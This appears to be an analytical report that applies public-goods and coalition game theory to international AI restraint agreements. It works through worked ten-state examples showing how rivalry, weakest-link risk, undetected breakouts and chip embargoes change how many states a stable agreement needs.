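# Relative military and economic advantage, and why AI restraint is not a pure public good

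## Public goods and the number of states expected to supply them

AI restraint is a state's choice to limit the pace, scale or capability of AI development on its territory, by a pause, a cap or a binding safety condition. The case for it rests mostly on the worry that an accident or misuse involving frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, would do damage across borders. On the simplest account, when one state slows its AI development, the lower chance of a worldwide disaster benefits people in Kenya as much as people in that state, but that state alone forgoes revenue, products and research.

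Economists have a theory of how many states will agree to supply a public good. They developed most of it for environmental treaties, and it usually predicts that few states will. The simple version leaves out the possibility that a state that holds back on AI may fall behind a rival that does not. That version is easier to follow, and its predictions provide a baseline for judging what rivalry changes.

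### How states supply a public good

A public good is something that nobody can stop others from enjoying and that one party's enjoyment does not use up. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are public goods. Ocean fish stocks are not, because although they are open to all, each catch leaves less for the next boat. A satellite network is not one either, because although it can take on one more user at no loss to the others, its owner can shut out anyone who does not pay.

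The problem with public goods is free-riding, which means enjoying the good without helping to provide it. Inside a country, the government can tax or regulate free-riders. No government stands above states, as the economist Scott Barrett pointed out in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), so an agreement among them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by joining it.

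The damage from free-riding depends on the aggregation technology, the rule by which separate contributions combine into the total supply. Cuts in greenhouse gases follow the aggregate-effort rule, under which supply is the sum of all contributions, so a tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same wherever it is avoided. Disease eradication follows the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the supply, so one country that fails to vaccinate against polio can prevent its eradication. Asteroid defence depends on the single best effort, since one country with a working missile system protects everyone.

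Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, places public goods on a spectrum from those that need every country to those that need only one, with goods that depend on countries' combined effort in between. He notes that eradicating polio needs every country, while limiting climate change does not, because a country like Monaco emits too little to affect the climate. Even goods that one country could supply alone tend to be undersupplied, because the leaders of each capable country would rather another country paid for them.

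Barrett's book also has a category, mutual restraint, for goods that states supply by agreeing what they will not do. His examples are the non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, and bans on nuclear testing and biotechnology research. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-run consequences of AI, reprinted his table comparing the categories. Mutual restraint needs no financing or cost-sharing, and it can rest on norms and customary law as well as treaties. But it is hard to enforce, because many countries would like a nuclear deterrent even though giving one up saves money.

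Mutual restraint doesn't fit neatly with the other categories, because it describes what states contribute but not how their contributions combine. A test ban that nine of ten nuclear states observe still prevents most of the fallout, so it works much like aggregate effort. The taboo on using nuclear weapons might not survive a single breach, which puts it closer to the weakest link. AI restraint is clearly a form of mutual restraint, but the predicted size of a coalition depends on whether restraint by some states provides some safety or whether there is none until every state agrees.

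### AI safety as a global public good

The AI Impacts essay was an early attempt to sort the AI problem into Barrett's categories. It covered a future in which governments, not technology companies, lead the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. AI Impacts classified the technical work of making such a system safe as a single best effort good, because one country's solution would serve everyone. Some country would probably make a substantial attempt, provided no race was under way.

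The political side of the problem called for mutual restraint, because a government in control of a superintelligence might use it only for its own country or allies, and preventing this requires every capable government to refrain. AI Impacts thought that fear of a rival's strategic advantage could easily start a race that put speed before safety. It suggested that a taboo like the one on nuclear weapons might develop if all the powers involved understood the danger equally well. So from early on, people who described AI safety as a public good also observed that states might want to be first.

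By 2024 "global public good" had become a common phrase in statements on AI, though people used it for different things. A group of AI scientists from China and the West, meeting in Venice that September, asked governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good, by which they chiefly meant technical safety protocols and ways to verify them. A Chinese report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July had applied the term to the ability to govern AI. The United Nations' advisory body on AI applied it more broadly, to scientific knowledge, standards and the capacity of poorer countries to take part.

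*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, published by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues in March 2025, compares these statements and asks how well the economics of public goods fits AI safety. It gives the standard argument for the label, which is that a developer or state pays the whole cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so it does less than would be best for all. The paper also matches parts of AI safety to aggregation technologies. Shared standards for assessing safety need aggregate effort, partly because developers can move to wherever the rules are lightest. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as specified, would be a single-best-effort good. The list omits mutual restraint, which matters because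 a pause or cap requires states to give up some AI development rather than provide something, as they do with standards, monitoring and proofs.

Two of the reservations that Blomquist and colleagues have about the public-good label bear directly on restraint. The first is that a state may hesitate to spend heavily on safety if it fears that its competitors will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. Blomquist and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The second is the "safety-capability paradox", in which research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, may help overseers but may also help to build more powerful and riskier systems. Incident-response procedures and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate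 from capability, but alignment research, which aims to make systems pursue the goals their designers intend, is not. States may therefore keep some safety work to themselves.

The entanglement of safety with capability is a bigger obstacle to sharing research than to restraint, because a state that declines to train a system has no findings to leak. Competition is a bigger obstacle to restraint, because a state that stops developing AI gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, while one that publishes a safety technique only gives them something they may not use.

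The paper also raises the concern that when a good belongs to everyone, no one may take responsibility for it, even though the few states and companies that build frontier systems should carry most of that responsibility. Developing countries may see safety requirements as a brake on their growth, as many did with limits on emissions. Both points concern who should contribute, which the coalition models that follow do not address because they predict only who will.

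### A worked example with ten states

The standard model has two stages. Each state first decides whether to join an agreement. The members then choose their policy together to maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) gives two conditions for a stable coalition: no member would do better by leaving (internal stability), and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability).

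Barrett worked out the simplest version, which is linear. Suppose there are N = 10 identical states, and each either restrains or does not. Each state that restrains gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b = 1, but loses c = 3.5 by doing so. No state will restrain alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. Yet if all ten restrain, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, which leaves it 6.5 better off than if none had.

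When one member of a coalition of k states restrains, the members together gain kb and that member loses c. Restraint is worthwhile for the coalition as a whole only if kb is at least c. If b is 1 and c is 3.5, three members who sign an agreement still won't restrain, because each act of restraint would gain them 3 in total and lose them 3.5. A fourth member raises the gain to 4, which is enough for the coalition to restrain. The table gives the payoffs that determine whether members stay or leave.

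| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joins gets | All ten states together get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | no outsiders | no outsiders | 65 |

With four members, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the remaining three no longer find restraint worthwhile, the arrangement collapses, and the leaver gets 0, so each member stays. An outsider gets the benefit of 4 without restraining itself. Joining would raise the benefit to 5 but leave it with only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so it stays out.

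A coalition of five is unstable for the same reason. Each member gets 1.5, but a member that leaves gets 4, because the other four will keep restraining. Leaving a larger coalition brings the same gain of 2.5; a state that leaves a coalition of all ten, for example, goes from 6.5 to 9. A coalition of three is too small to be stable, because an outsider can raise its payoff from 0 to 0.5 by joining. An outsider neither gains nor loses by joining a coalition of one or two. Karp and Simon assume that an indifferent state joins, so those sizes are also unstable, and four is the only stable size.

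The four members stay together because each is indispensable. The model does not assume that they are more public-spirited than outsiders, and they do much worse, with a payoff of 0.5 against 4, so every state would prefer to be one of the six outsiders. Because the states are identical, the model cannot predict which of them will join. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows that if they decide in turn, the first six stay out and the last four have to join because nobody else is left. He concedes that real countries are nothing like identical.

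### Why large coalitions go with small gains

In the linear model, the stable number of restraining states is c/b rounded up to the next whole number, where c is the cost of restraint and b is the benefit that one state's restraint brings to each of the others. The number of states in the world doesn't affect it, as long as there are enough of them. Unexpectedly, a lower cost can shrink the coalition and reduce the total gain. If c fell from 3.5 to 1.5, two states would be enough to make restraint worthwhile, so the stable coalition would shrink from four to two and the total gain to the ten states would drop from 26 to 17. If c rose to 9.5, restraint would be worthwhile only if every state took part, so all ten would restrain, for a gain of 0.5 each.

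In Barrett's extreme example, b is 1 and c is 149. Full cooperation among 150 countries is then self-enforcing, but each country gains 150 and gives up 149, for a net gain of 1. He finds that, in general, states can sustain a nearly universal agreement of this kind only when the total gains from it are small. When the potential gains are largest, states capture the smallest share of them through a self-enforcing treaty. In the ten-state example with c = 3.5, the coalition of four produces a total net gain of 26 out of a possible 65, or 40%.

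States deal with one another for decades, so a state that defects now can be punished later. Game theorists have long known that the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation in a group of any size if the players are patient enough. Barrett accepts this result but doubts that states would carry out the threat, because they can always renegotiate. Suppose all ten states are restraining and one defects for a year. To make amends, it must restrain alone for a year while the other nine develop freely. Each of the nine gets a payoff of 1 in that year, but would get 6.5 if all ten went back to restraint instead. The defector therefore knows that the nine will drop the punishment.

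A group of four would carry out the punishment, since that gives each state 1 and forgiveness gives 0.5. A group of five would not, because forgiveness is worth 1.5, so the limit is again four. Barrett proves that no other strategy does better if the states called on to punish can renegotiate. The two calculations treat time very differently, so it is reassuring that they agree.

Some scholars of international law answer that states generally keep the treaties they sign. Barrett grants this for the sake of argument, but it does not change the ten-state example, where every member already complies. The problem is that no norm requires a sovereign state to sign in the first place. The worst a cheating member can do is what it would do if it left, so a threat that keeps members from leaving will also keep them from cheating. In this model, deterring free-riders is therefore the harder task.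 The argument assumes that every state can see what the others are doing, which is reasonable for the output of a chemical plant but less certain for the training of an AI model.

Evidence for the prediction that only a handful of states will participate is mixed. Karp and Simon report moderate support for low participation in laboratory versions of the simplest game, but nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett explains this partly by arguing that the gains from cooperation were small in his sense, because each industrial country would have benefited enough from a ban to want one even if no other country had followed. He also points out that the treaty penalises free-riding by restricting trade between parties and non-parties. Anomaly adds that there were cheap substitutes for these chemicals, unlike for fossil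 fuels. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only the 38 wealthiest countries and left more than 150 others free to ride. The model thus seems to describe treaties that have no means of rewarding members or penalising outsiders, and negotiators can sometimes add such incentives.

### Restraint that comes in degrees

In the ten-state example, a state either restrains or does not, which suits a pause. A cap on the computing power that developers may use for training can be tight or loose, and members can tighten it as their number grows. Karp and Simon study coalitions of this kind, using pollution cuts as their case, and find that the pessimism of the earlier literature depends on the particular cost curves used.

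A state deciding whether to join such a coalition compares the loss from raising its own effort to the existing members' level with the gain from their response. Once it joins, the other members all raise their efforts further because each takes one more country's benefit into account. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort, rises with effort. If marginal cost rises in a straight line, the gain makes up for the loss only up to the third member, so the stable coalition has three states, however steep the line is. With ten states in total, Karp and Simon's formula implies that this coalition achieves about 12% of the gain that all ten could achieve together. If marginal cost rises at an increasing rate, the stable coalition has at most two states.

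Marginal cost may also flatten out beyond a certain level of effort. Existing members then do much more when a new state joins, which makes joining attractive. Karp and Simon prove that in this case a coalition of any size can be stable, including one that contains every state. A country that can replace coal first with gas and then with solar power may face such a cost curve, because its costs move in steps from one technology to the next. But Karp and Simon warn that in examples like this, the stability of a large coalition is fragile because it depends on the exact numbers.

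A later reply, *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019), accepts the proof but shows that large stable coalitions would usually achieve almost nothing. It uses a smooth version of the flattening curve, and in its most striking case 23 of 100 countries form a stable coalition. To make membership worthwhile for the 23rd country, the other 22 must multiply their efforts by about 130 when it joins. Each earlier addition also required a large multiplication, so the members' efforts must have started at almost nothing, and each of the 23 ends up doing about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁶ of what it would do if all 100 cooperated. A large coalition can achieve something only if the cost curve stops flattening at precisely the level of effort the stable coalition reaches, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

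These papers concern pollution, and nobody knows how the cost of AI restraint rises with its strictness. The cost might rise steeply as a cap becomes more severe, in which case the limit of two or three states applies. Or most of the cost might come with the first serious restriction, with further tightening adding little. The theory therefore does not predict a coalition of four, or of any other particular size. It does give a reason to distrust the number of signatories as a measure of success, since the easiest way to make a large coalition stable is to require very little of its members.

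### All or none

The analysis so far has assumed aggregate effort, under which each restraining state adds the same amount of safety. Under the weakest-link rule, restraint produces safety only if every state restrains. Suppose there are still ten states and restraint still has a cost of 3.5, but each state receives a benefit of 10 if all ten restrain and nothing otherwise. If all ten restrain, each is 6.5 better off, as before. A state that leaves now eliminates the benefit for everyone, including itself, and falls to 0, so no state wants to leave. If only nine restrain, each of the nine loses 3.5, so no state will restrain unless it trusts all the others to do so. The predicted outcome is therefore that either all ten states restrain or none do.

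Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to cooperate. One state that cannot or will not restrain itself is enough to undo the effort of all the rest, so no state can free-ride, but each may hold back if it doubts the others. Polio eradication has this structure, which gives rich countries a reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

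Whether AI restraint follows the aggregate-effort or the weakest-link rule depends on where the danger comes from. If the chance of disaster grows with the number of frontier projects under way, each project that stops reduces the risk, and aggregate effort is the better description. If a single reckless project could cause the disaster, and sooner or later would, the weakest-link rule fits better, because restraint by some states only changes which state's project causes it. The truth may well lie in between, with partial restraint reducing the risk less than proportionally. Even under the weakest-link rule, agreement is less difficult than it might seem, because it requires only the states able to build such systems, which are far fewer than the states that would suffer from them.

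Under either rule, the worst a state that stays out can do to participating states is benefit from their restraint without contributing, or make that restraint useless. A country that emits carbon freely while its neighbours cut back does not usually become able to coerce them, but a state that develops AI while its rivals hold back might. A rival here is any state whose AI progress could change another's military or economic position. A positional stake is what a state loses, and its rival gains, when it holds back and the rival does not. Relative gains are gains that a state judges by comparison with another state's. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind.

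## How relative position changes the predicted size of a coalition

The ten-state example includes a benefit b from shared safety and a cost c for what the restraining state gives up. It omits the positional stake, which is the military or market advantage that rivals gain over that state if they keep developing.

### Safety, sacrifice and position

When one of the two states loses position, the other gains the same amount, which is not true of lost revenue. The loss of position also depends on what the rival does. A country that trains no frontier models for a year goes without that year's models whatever other countries do, but it loses position only to countries that kept training them.

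Recent models of AI races include the same elements. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two AI firms earn profits that grow with their own capability at a rate α and shrink with their rival's at a smaller rate β, until a disaster ends the profits of both. If both develop at full speed, their profits grow at α − β, and each gives up this growth in a joint pause. A firm that pauses alone gives up α, because its profits shrink at β while its rival advances. This is β more than it would give up in a joint pause, and its rival's profits grow faster by the same β than when both were racing. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

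In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) similarly argues that a country that restrains itself alone is exposed to the other country's progress, but if both pause, neither concedes anything and their shares of strategic control stay the same. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also separate a catastrophe that would hurt both rival states from a "winner's advantage", which ranges from nothing to winner-takes-all.

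Whether a state should exercise restraint depends on how large these effects are. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes how one actor's acceleration endangers everyone and weakens its competitors' relative position, and concludes that accelerating is the best choice whatever the competitors do. That follows only if what a state sacrifices directly through restraint, plus the position it loses, outweighs its own share of the added safety.

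*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses illustrative numbers and reaches a different result. Two states get 5 each if neither races. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Leaving aside anything states give up by restraining themselves, this amounts to a loss of 3.5 for each state from the greater danger, plus a transfer of 1.5 to the state that races. The racer ends up worse off than under joint restraint because it loses more from the danger than it gains from its improved position.

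### The ten states as rivals

Adding the transfer to the ten-state model shows how it affects the size of a coalition. This extension is an illustration worked out for this report, not a published result, and its numbers are arbitrary. All N = 10 states are now rivals. Each state that restrains still gives every state a benefit of b = 1 and bears a cost of c = 3.5, but it also loses d to each rival that does not restrain, and that rival gains d.

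If k states restrain, each of them gets kb − c − d(N − k), and each outsider gets kb + dk. If nobody restrains, everyone gets 0. The members are therefore better off restraining together only if

k ≥ (c + dN) / (b + d).

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is the size of the minimum viable coalition, the smallest group of states that are better off restraining together than not restraining at all. The table shows how this size grows with d.

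| d | Minimum viable coalition | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Gain from leaving if the others carry on | All ten states together get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 | 39 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 14 | 11.5 | 45.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 24 | 20.5 | 52 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.5 | 54 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders | 56.5 | 65 |

Nine states are enough until d reaches 5.5. Above that, restraint pays only if all ten take part.

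The minimum viable coalition is also the stable one, for the same reason as before. When d = 1, seven members each get 7 − 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. If one left, the remaining six would each get 6 − 3.5 − 4 = −1.5 if they kept restraining, so they would stop restraining and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider gets 14 and would get only 2.5 if it joined, so it stays out. A coalition of eight would lose a member, because the other seven would keep restraining without it.

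A state that leaves the coalition while the other members stay gains c − b + d(N − 1). It saves the cost c and loses the benefit b of its own restraint. It also stops losing d to each outsider and starts taking d from each remaining member, which adds d for each of its N − 1 rivals. With d = 5, the gain from leaving is 47.5, compared with 2.5 when states don't compete for position.

The ten states together do better as d rises. A higher cost of restraint can also produce a large coalition, but it uses up most of what the coalition achieves. If c were 8.5 and d were 0, nine states would restrain and all ten together would gain 13.5. With c = 3.5 and d = 5, nine also restrain, but the total gain is 58.5. The totals differ because c is a cost that reduces the total, while d only transfers gains between states.

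The larger predicted coalition gives little reason for optimism. At d = 5, nine governments have to act together where four were enough before, and they have to accept that the tenth gets 54 while each of them gets 0.5. Every state would want to be the tenth. In the model, the nine accept this because the alternative is 0, but a real government might well prefer no agreement to one that makes a rival dominant.

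The zero-sum assumption is also doubtful, since a state that falls behind may lose more than its rival gains. Suppose that a restraining state loses 6 for each rival that races, but the rival gains nothing of value from its improved position. Restraint is again worthwhile only if all ten states take part. But a member that leaves the complete coalition while the others stay gains only 2.5, the same as without rivalry. No member of a complete coalition is losing position, so the temptation to leave comes only from what a state would save by ending its restraint and what it could win. Fear of losing position therefore affects how many states an agreement needs, but not how tempting it is to leave once all have joined.

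### When one defector removes all the safety

In the weakest-link version of the example, each state got 10 if all ten restrained and nothing otherwise. Without rivalry, this was an assurance game, because a state that raced alone got 0 instead of 6.5.

With rivalry, that state still destroys the benefit, but it also takes d from each of the nine others, gaining 9d. Racing is the better choice if 9d is more than 6.5, that is, if d is more than about 0.72. If some of the others are racing too, a state that holds back gives up 3.5 and loses position for no benefit, so racing is again better. When d is above 0.72, racing is therefore better whatever the others do, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

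The change matters because the two games call for different remedies. In an assurance game, trust among states is enough to sustain restraint, and a credible announcement may be enough to start it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that is certain the others will show restraint has even more reason to race. A transfer d of about 7% of the benefit at stake is enough to turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because the defector collects it from each of nine rivals. With a single rival, d would have to exceed 6.5.

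### A breakout that the others do not see

The coalition table assumes that the other members notice a departure at once and can adjust, while the weakest-link game assumes that they do not react at all. In practice, the outcome depends on how long they take to react to a breakout, meaning a party's secret or open return to development while the others are still holding back.

Go back to the version in which each state's restraint adds some safety, and suppose that all ten have agreed to restrain for a fixed period. One of them breaks out in secret. The other nine keep restraining for a share s of the period, then discover the breakout, and from then on everybody races and gets 0. While the breakout goes unseen, the defector gets 9 + 9d. It would have received 6.5 by complying throughout, so it complies only if

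s ≤ 6.5 / (9(1 + d)).

With no rivalry (d = 0), a breakout could go undetected for up to 72% of the period without making defection worthwhile. The limit falls to 36% if d is 1 and to 12% if d is 5. In a ten-year agreement, members would have about seven years to discover a secret project if there were no rivalry, and a little over one year if d were 5.

The formula makes the generous assumption that all ten states race once the breakout is detected. At d = 1, the nine loyal states would still get 4.5 each by continuing their restraint without the defector, so the defector may doubt that they would ever resume racing. Once d exceeds 5.5, continued restraint would leave them worse off than racing, and the threat becomes credible. But stronger rivalry also shortens the time they have to detect a breakout, which by then is at most a ninth of the period.

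The formula also assumes that the defector's advantage disappears as soon as the others resume. If the defector kept some of its lead, the limit would be even tighter. Fudenberg and Koh find that a pause is harder to sustain when developers can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a defector can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Gan calls the time a country has to act on a secret advance the "response window."

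### Counting rivals

N in these formulas is the number of rivals, and most states are not rivals in frontier AI. If Kenya stays out of an agreement and trains no frontier model, no member loses position to it. A coalition that has to include every rival may therefore be very small.

Suppose only two states create the risk. Each one's restraint is then worth b = 5 to each state, so joint restraint still brings each a benefit of 10, and each still gives up 3.5 by restraining. Without rivalry, each would restrain even if the other did not, because it would gain 5 and lose 3.5. With rivalry, a state that restrains alone also loses d, so it does so only if d is below 1.5. In that range, *The Tragedy of Productivity*'s claim that acceleration is always best is therefore wrong for two such states. If d is above 1.5, they face a prisoner's dilemma, which an agreement between the two is enough to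 solve if each can see what the other is doing.

Two rivals can also tolerate more secrecy than ten. At d = 5, a breakout becomes advantageous only if it goes unseen for more than 65% of the period, compared with 12% when there are ten rivals. Much of this difference arises because the defector gains position over one state instead of nine. If position over a single rival mattered as much as position over all nine, so that d was 45, the limit would be 13%. Having few rivals therefore helps little if the one that matters could cripple the state.

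Roussel and colleagues model only two states, on the grounds that so few places have the computing infrastructure and talent for superintelligence. That is a fair description today, but a pause gives other states time to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and did nothing about anyone else, the next closest developer would probably reach them in a couple of years. Their proposed halt could last decades, so the number of rivals would grow during it.

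The proposed agreement would separate the states that decide its rules from those that have to comply. The United States and China would form an initial executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. Limiting the number of parties needed to change the rules would keep the agreement flexible, while membership would expand to as many countries as possible. The two leading states would therefore start the coalition but might not remain its only necessary members.

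Unlike the ten identical states, real rivals differ in how likely they are to win. A state that is well ahead gives up a good chance of winning if it pauses, while one that is behind may welcome a pause. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that, for a treaty between two states, even a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race may gain by joining, given plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the probability of doom. If the leader would not gain, the state that is behind can offer concessions to make joining worthwhile.

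### Coalitions that help outsiders and coalitions that harm them

Economists have studied many other groups whose actions affect non-members, such as cartels and trade blocs. According to *Stable Organizations with Externalities* (Currarini, 2002), Sang-Seung Yi found that the behaviour of these groups depends largely on whether forming a coalition helps or harms non-members.

In *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, Eyckmans and Finus (2009) say a coalition has positive externalities if, each time it gains a member, no remaining outsider is worse off and at least one is better off. It has negative externalities if, each time it gains a member, no remaining outsider is better off and at least one is worse off. Firms that restrict output together have positive externalities, because the higher price benefits competitors that did not join. Countries that abolish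 tariffs among themselves and set a common tariff on everyone else may harm those left out. In the literature they review, positive externalities encourage free-riding and keep stable coalitions small, while negative externalities draw outsiders in and make stable coalitions large.

AI restraint has positive externalities, and rivalry strengthens them. Each additional member gives an outsider a benefit of b without rivalry and b + d with it. The stable coalition in the table still grows as d rises, because with fewer members, restraint would not benefit those taking part. Outsiders do far better than members in every row that has outsiders, so states are not joining to escape a bad position outside. Rivalry therefore raises the number of states an agreement needs and also strengthens each state's incentive to stay out.

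Free-riding of this kind also occurs outside treaties. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* studies firms that share research from which outsiders also profit. As a group, the firms would do best if they all joined a single coalition, but such a coalition rarely forms.

Members might try to prevent departures by dividing the gains differently. Eyckmans and Finus show that this can work if a coalition produces enough to give every member at least what it would get by leaving. Ten restraining states produce a total of 65. Without rivalry, a state that leaves while the others keep restraining gets 9, so the ten would need 90. With d = 1, a state that leaves gets 18, so they would need 180. Payments can compensate for differences between a leader and a follower, but they cannot keep a coalition together when every member could do so much better by leaving.

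Membership rules can also discourage free-riding. *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) finds that, where outsiders benefit, agreements are easier to sustain if membership is exclusive rather than open to anyone, and if forming a coalition requires more consensus. An AI treaty could be written to take effect only after every named rival had ratified it, so that no rival could stay out and count on the others to restrain anyway. Again, the others might not keep to this rule if one rival refused. At d = 1, nine states would still gain 4.5 each without the tenth, which gives them a reason to go ahead.

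### Withholding chips and markets

A restraint coalition can also put outsiders at a disadvantage. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a certification scheme, proposed by Trager and colleagues, under which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scher and colleagues propose that members stop exporting AI chips and the inputs for making them, and use sanctions and visa bans where needed. Their proposal would also offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

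These measures would turn the agreement into something like a club, an arrangement whose benefits members share and can keep from others. Some political scientists have argued that international economic cooperation works this way in general. Governments that worry about relative gains have a reason to admit only states whose gains they do not fear. This is a problem for AI restraint, because a government most needs restraint from the states whose gains it fears most. Access to chips may be a good inducement for a small country far from the frontier, but offering it to a rival could help the rival catch up.

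The ten-state example gives a rough idea of how strong a penalty would have to be. Suppose each member withholds goods worth e from each outsider, without losing anything itself. If one state leaves a coalition of ten and the others stay, it loses 9e. With b = 1 and c = 3.5, it stays if e is at least d + 0.28. Each member's penalty must therefore slightly more than offset the position the defector would take from that member.

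A smaller coalition needs a harsher penalty, because fewer states impose it. When d is 1, seven members can attract an eighth only if e is at least 1.64, while ten can hold together if e is at least 1.28. If e is between these values, coalitions of seven and ten are both stable. A complete coalition of ten would survive, but one that started with seven would never grow to ten. This is a reason to bring in all the rivals at the start, if they can be persuaded, rather than rely on recruiting the last few later.

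Withholding chips, unlike withholding wheat, also slows the outsider's AI development. Gan finds that a follower takes longer to catch up when its own research is cut or when less knowledge reaches it from the leader. In the ten-state example, slowing the outsider would reduce d. If export controls lowered d from 2 to 0.5, the minimum viable coalition would fall from eight states to six.

One objection to excluding a rival is that it may race harder. It may invest heavily in its own chip industry, or conclude that the coalition's real purpose is to keep it weak. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, raised a similar concern, arguing that states that cut economic ties to limit a rival's gains must also consider how much economic conflict worsens the threat. He thought that concern about relative gains would not prevent economic cooperation after the Cold War, partly because alliances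 were fluid enough that a state could seldom make itself safer by trading less.

The objection has considerable force in the example. Seven states get 0.5 each when d is 1. If their embargo provoked the excluded rivals into an effort that raised d to 2, each member would get −2.5, and the coalition would collapse unless an eighth state joined. An embargo may reduce the number of states needed or increase it, depending on whether it slows the rivals more than it spurs them on. Coalition theory does not predict which will happen, because that depends on how hard the goods are to replace and on what the rivals think the embargo is for.

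Restraint and exclusion also call for different responses when a member leaves. Currarini points out that if the remaining members stay together, a leaver does well where outsiders benefit from a coalition and badly where outsiders suffer from it. If they split up, the reverse is true. The best way to discourage departures is therefore for a restraint agreement to lapse when a rival leaves, but for the remaining members to maintain an embargo. An agreement that combines restraint with an embargo would have to let its members resume development while keeping them united against the defector, which is possible but would need careful drafting.

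A coalition that harms outsiders may still not end up including everyone. Belleflamme studied associations of firms that cooperate to cut their costs before competing. He shows that when the firms differ, two associations can form, each made up of the firms with the strongest preference for it. Earlier analyses had predicted a single association of all the firms, but that result depends on the firms being alike. States differ in their alliances and political systems at least as much as firms do in their preferences. A bloc that withheld chips from outsiders might therefore provoke a second bloc with its own chips and markets, leaving two rival groups with no restraint between them.

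### Lost competitiveness in climate policy

Relative position also matters in climate policy. A country that taxes carbon may lose steel and cement production to countries that do not, which gain the factories and jobs. In the ten-state example, a transfer of only d = 0.1 raises the minimum viable coalition from four states to five. The simplest environmental models leave out this transfer, even though they were built for problems like climate policy.

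But less is usually at stake. Heavy industry is a limited part of most rich economies, and a charge on the carbon in imported goods can protect domestic producers in their home market. Some countries even improve their relative position by acting early, because they build industries that make solar panels or batteries.

AI restraint differs from climate policy in the size of d, which depends on what a lead in AI is worth. If a lead brought little more than higher profits for a few companies, governments could treat restraint largely as they treat cuts in emissions. But they could not if a lead allowed one state to disable another's weapons, because no border charge could restore the military position of the state that had held back.

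## When states care about relative position

International relations scholars have argued since the 1980s about how much states care when others gain more than they do. Their answers bear on the size of d, the position that a restraining state loses to each rival that keeps developing AI, and on whether governments care about position out of fear or ambition. Most wrote about trade, arms and alliances, so applying their theories to AI takes some care.

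Realists hold that each state has to look after its own survival because no higher authority will protect it. Liberal institutionalists agree that no such authority exists, but think states can still cooperate for mutual gain with the help of institutions that expose cheating. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that the institutionalists had misunderstood the realist view of how this lack of authority, or anarchy, affects states. On his account, a state worries both that a partner will cheat and that an honest partner will gain more than it does.

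### Subtracting a rival's lead

Grieco described states as "defensive positionalists", whose main aim in any relationship is to keep others from improving their relative capabilities. Such a state may turn down a large gain if its partner would gain even more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines the formula that Grieco used to express this. If V is a state's own payoff and W is its partner's, the state's utility is

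U = V − k(W − V),

where k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. Grieco thought that k was above zero even between allies. He expected it to be higher between adversaries, and higher when a state can easily convert its gains into military power.

A high k can turn a game that favours cooperation into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that two states get 4 each if both restrain their AI development and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3, because the added danger outweighs what it gains, and the other gets 1. The table gives A's utility, then B's, for states that ignore the gap (k = 0) and for states that give it as much weight as their own payoff (k = 1).

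| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | k = 0: 4, 4; k = 1: 4, 4 | k = 0: 1, 3; k = 1: −1, 5 |
| A races | k = 0: 3, 1; k = 1: 5, −1 | k = 0: 2, 2; k = 1: 2, 2 |

When k is 0, this is an assurance game, because each state prefers to restrain if it expects the other to. When k is 1, a state that races alone gets 5, its payoff of 3 plus its lead of 2, and the state it leaves behind gets -1, its payoff of 1 minus the same 2. Racing is then better whatever the other state does, although both still prefer joint restraint to a race. Racing becomes the dominant choice once k passes 0.5.

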